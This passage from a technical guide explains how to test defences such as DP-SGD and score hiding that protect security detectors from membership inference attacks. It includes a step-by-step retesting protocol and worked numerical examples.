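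*DIME* calls DP-SGD a complete defence for such image generators, but *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026) found that it left some leakage in models that generate synthetic text. DP-SGD lowered the average AUC of the best attacks from 0.80 to 0.59, and the remaining leakage was concentrated in unusual records. The two papers tested different models and attacks, but *DIME* averaged its results over all photographs, which could also have hidden a few exposed ones.

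DP-SGD does not work for boosted trees or random forests because their training algorithms choose split points and leaf values instead of adjusting weights by gradient descent. These models need a differentially private tree algorithm or synthetic training data from a differentially private generator.

### Returning verdicts without scores

A detector that returns only "malicious" or "benign" blocks attacks that need scores, such as the loss threshold attack, LiRA and RMIA. Hiding the scores needs no retraining and leaves the verdicts unchanged, but security analysts can no longer sort alerts by score or choose their own threshold. Rounding scores into a few bands is a compromise that leaks less than exact scores.

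Returning only the verdict does not remove anything the detector has memorised. The correctness rule still works. Attacks that change a record until the verdict flips also work, though a limit on the number of queries slows them. Adding random noise to each answer helps less than it seems to, because an attacker who can repeat a query can average the noise away.

None of this protects a detector installed on the attacker's own computer if the attacker can extract the weights. Tran and colleagues found that access to a generator's internals could raise the attack's true positive rate by up to 0.5. Chu and colleagues mention a drastic option for traffic generators, which is to publish only the artificial data and give outsiders no access to the model.

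### Running the test again

The second test should differ from the first only in the defence:

1. Keep the same members, held-out sample and target false positive rate. A new split would add chance differences to the comparison.
2. Retrain the target detector on the same members with the defence switched on. If the defence needs validation data, take those records from outside the evaluation set.
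3. Retrain the shadow models with the same defence and settings, and set the attack's threshold again.
4. Run more than one attack, including at least one designed to get around the defence.
5. Measure the attack separately on the most exposed records.
6. Compare defences at equal detection quality.

The third step is easy to skip because shadow models take so long to train, but skipping it can make a useless defence look effective. For example, a malicious file's log-odds might average 3.8 on shadow models trained with it and 2.2 on those trained without it, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.8. If a defence only lowers every score by 1, the target might now give the file 2.8. With the old shadow models, LiRA's ratio is 0.29, which looks like evidence that the file was not in the training set. With retrained shadow models, the averages also fall by 1 and the ratio is 11.8, the same as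 without the defence.

Bertoli shows why testing a defence with only one attack is not enough. The experiment used a model that predicts the seed colour of soybean plants from their genes. With differential privacy at an epsilon of 200, a simplified version of LiRA found none of the members at a false positive rate of about 1%, but a combination of seven attack classifiers and the loss found 31%. Without differential privacy, the simplified LiRA found 92% of members and the combination found 46%. The 31% was only four of the 13 members, but that was enough to show that the defence had not removed the leak.

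In the fifth step, the tester should keep the list of exposed records from the first test and add a new ranking from the retrained models, because a defence may protect some records and leave others at risk. If the tester planted canaries, they should plant the same ones in the second detector. Rare attack types and small malware families are also worth checking as groups. In *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, the records that looked like outliers did not always leak most. On one medical dataset without differential privacy, the main audit had an AUC of 0.64, but the AUC was 0.77 for patients with at least eight conditions.

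With a differentially private detector, the tester should also compare each result with the formal limit. In the same audit, an attack found 16% of members at a false positive rate of at most 5%, with an epsilon of 0.5. The limit for those values is about 8.2%, plus δ. The excess could come from chance, from choosing the best of several attacks, or from a mismatch in what counts as one record. A tester who gets such a result should repeat the test on fresh records with the attack fixed in advance, then check the training code if the excess remains.

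Equal detection quality matters because a detector that has learned nothing from its training data has nothing to leak. In the F-NIDS tests, noise seemed to weaken the attack mainly because it made the detector worse. Bertoli's results show the same problem with a stronger defence. At an epsilon of 10, both attacks found no members at low false positive rates. But in a simulation of the shared training, the private model was only 16% to 47% accurate, compared with about 93% without noise and about 25% for guessing among the four seed colours.

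To compare defences fairly, the tester can set every detector's threshold so that it raises false alarms on 1% of benign records, then adjust each defence until the detectors catch the same share of attacks. The tester should also set a minimum detection rate for each rare attack type in advance. A defence that cannot reach these detection rates at any setting is unsuitable, even if it leaks little.

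Small improvements may be due to chance. Suppose an attack finds 200 of 20,000 members before the defence and 160 after it. The difference of 40 is only about twice its sampling error of 19, and retraining the detector can also change the results. Training both versions several times with different random seeds will show whether the defence consistently reduces the leak.
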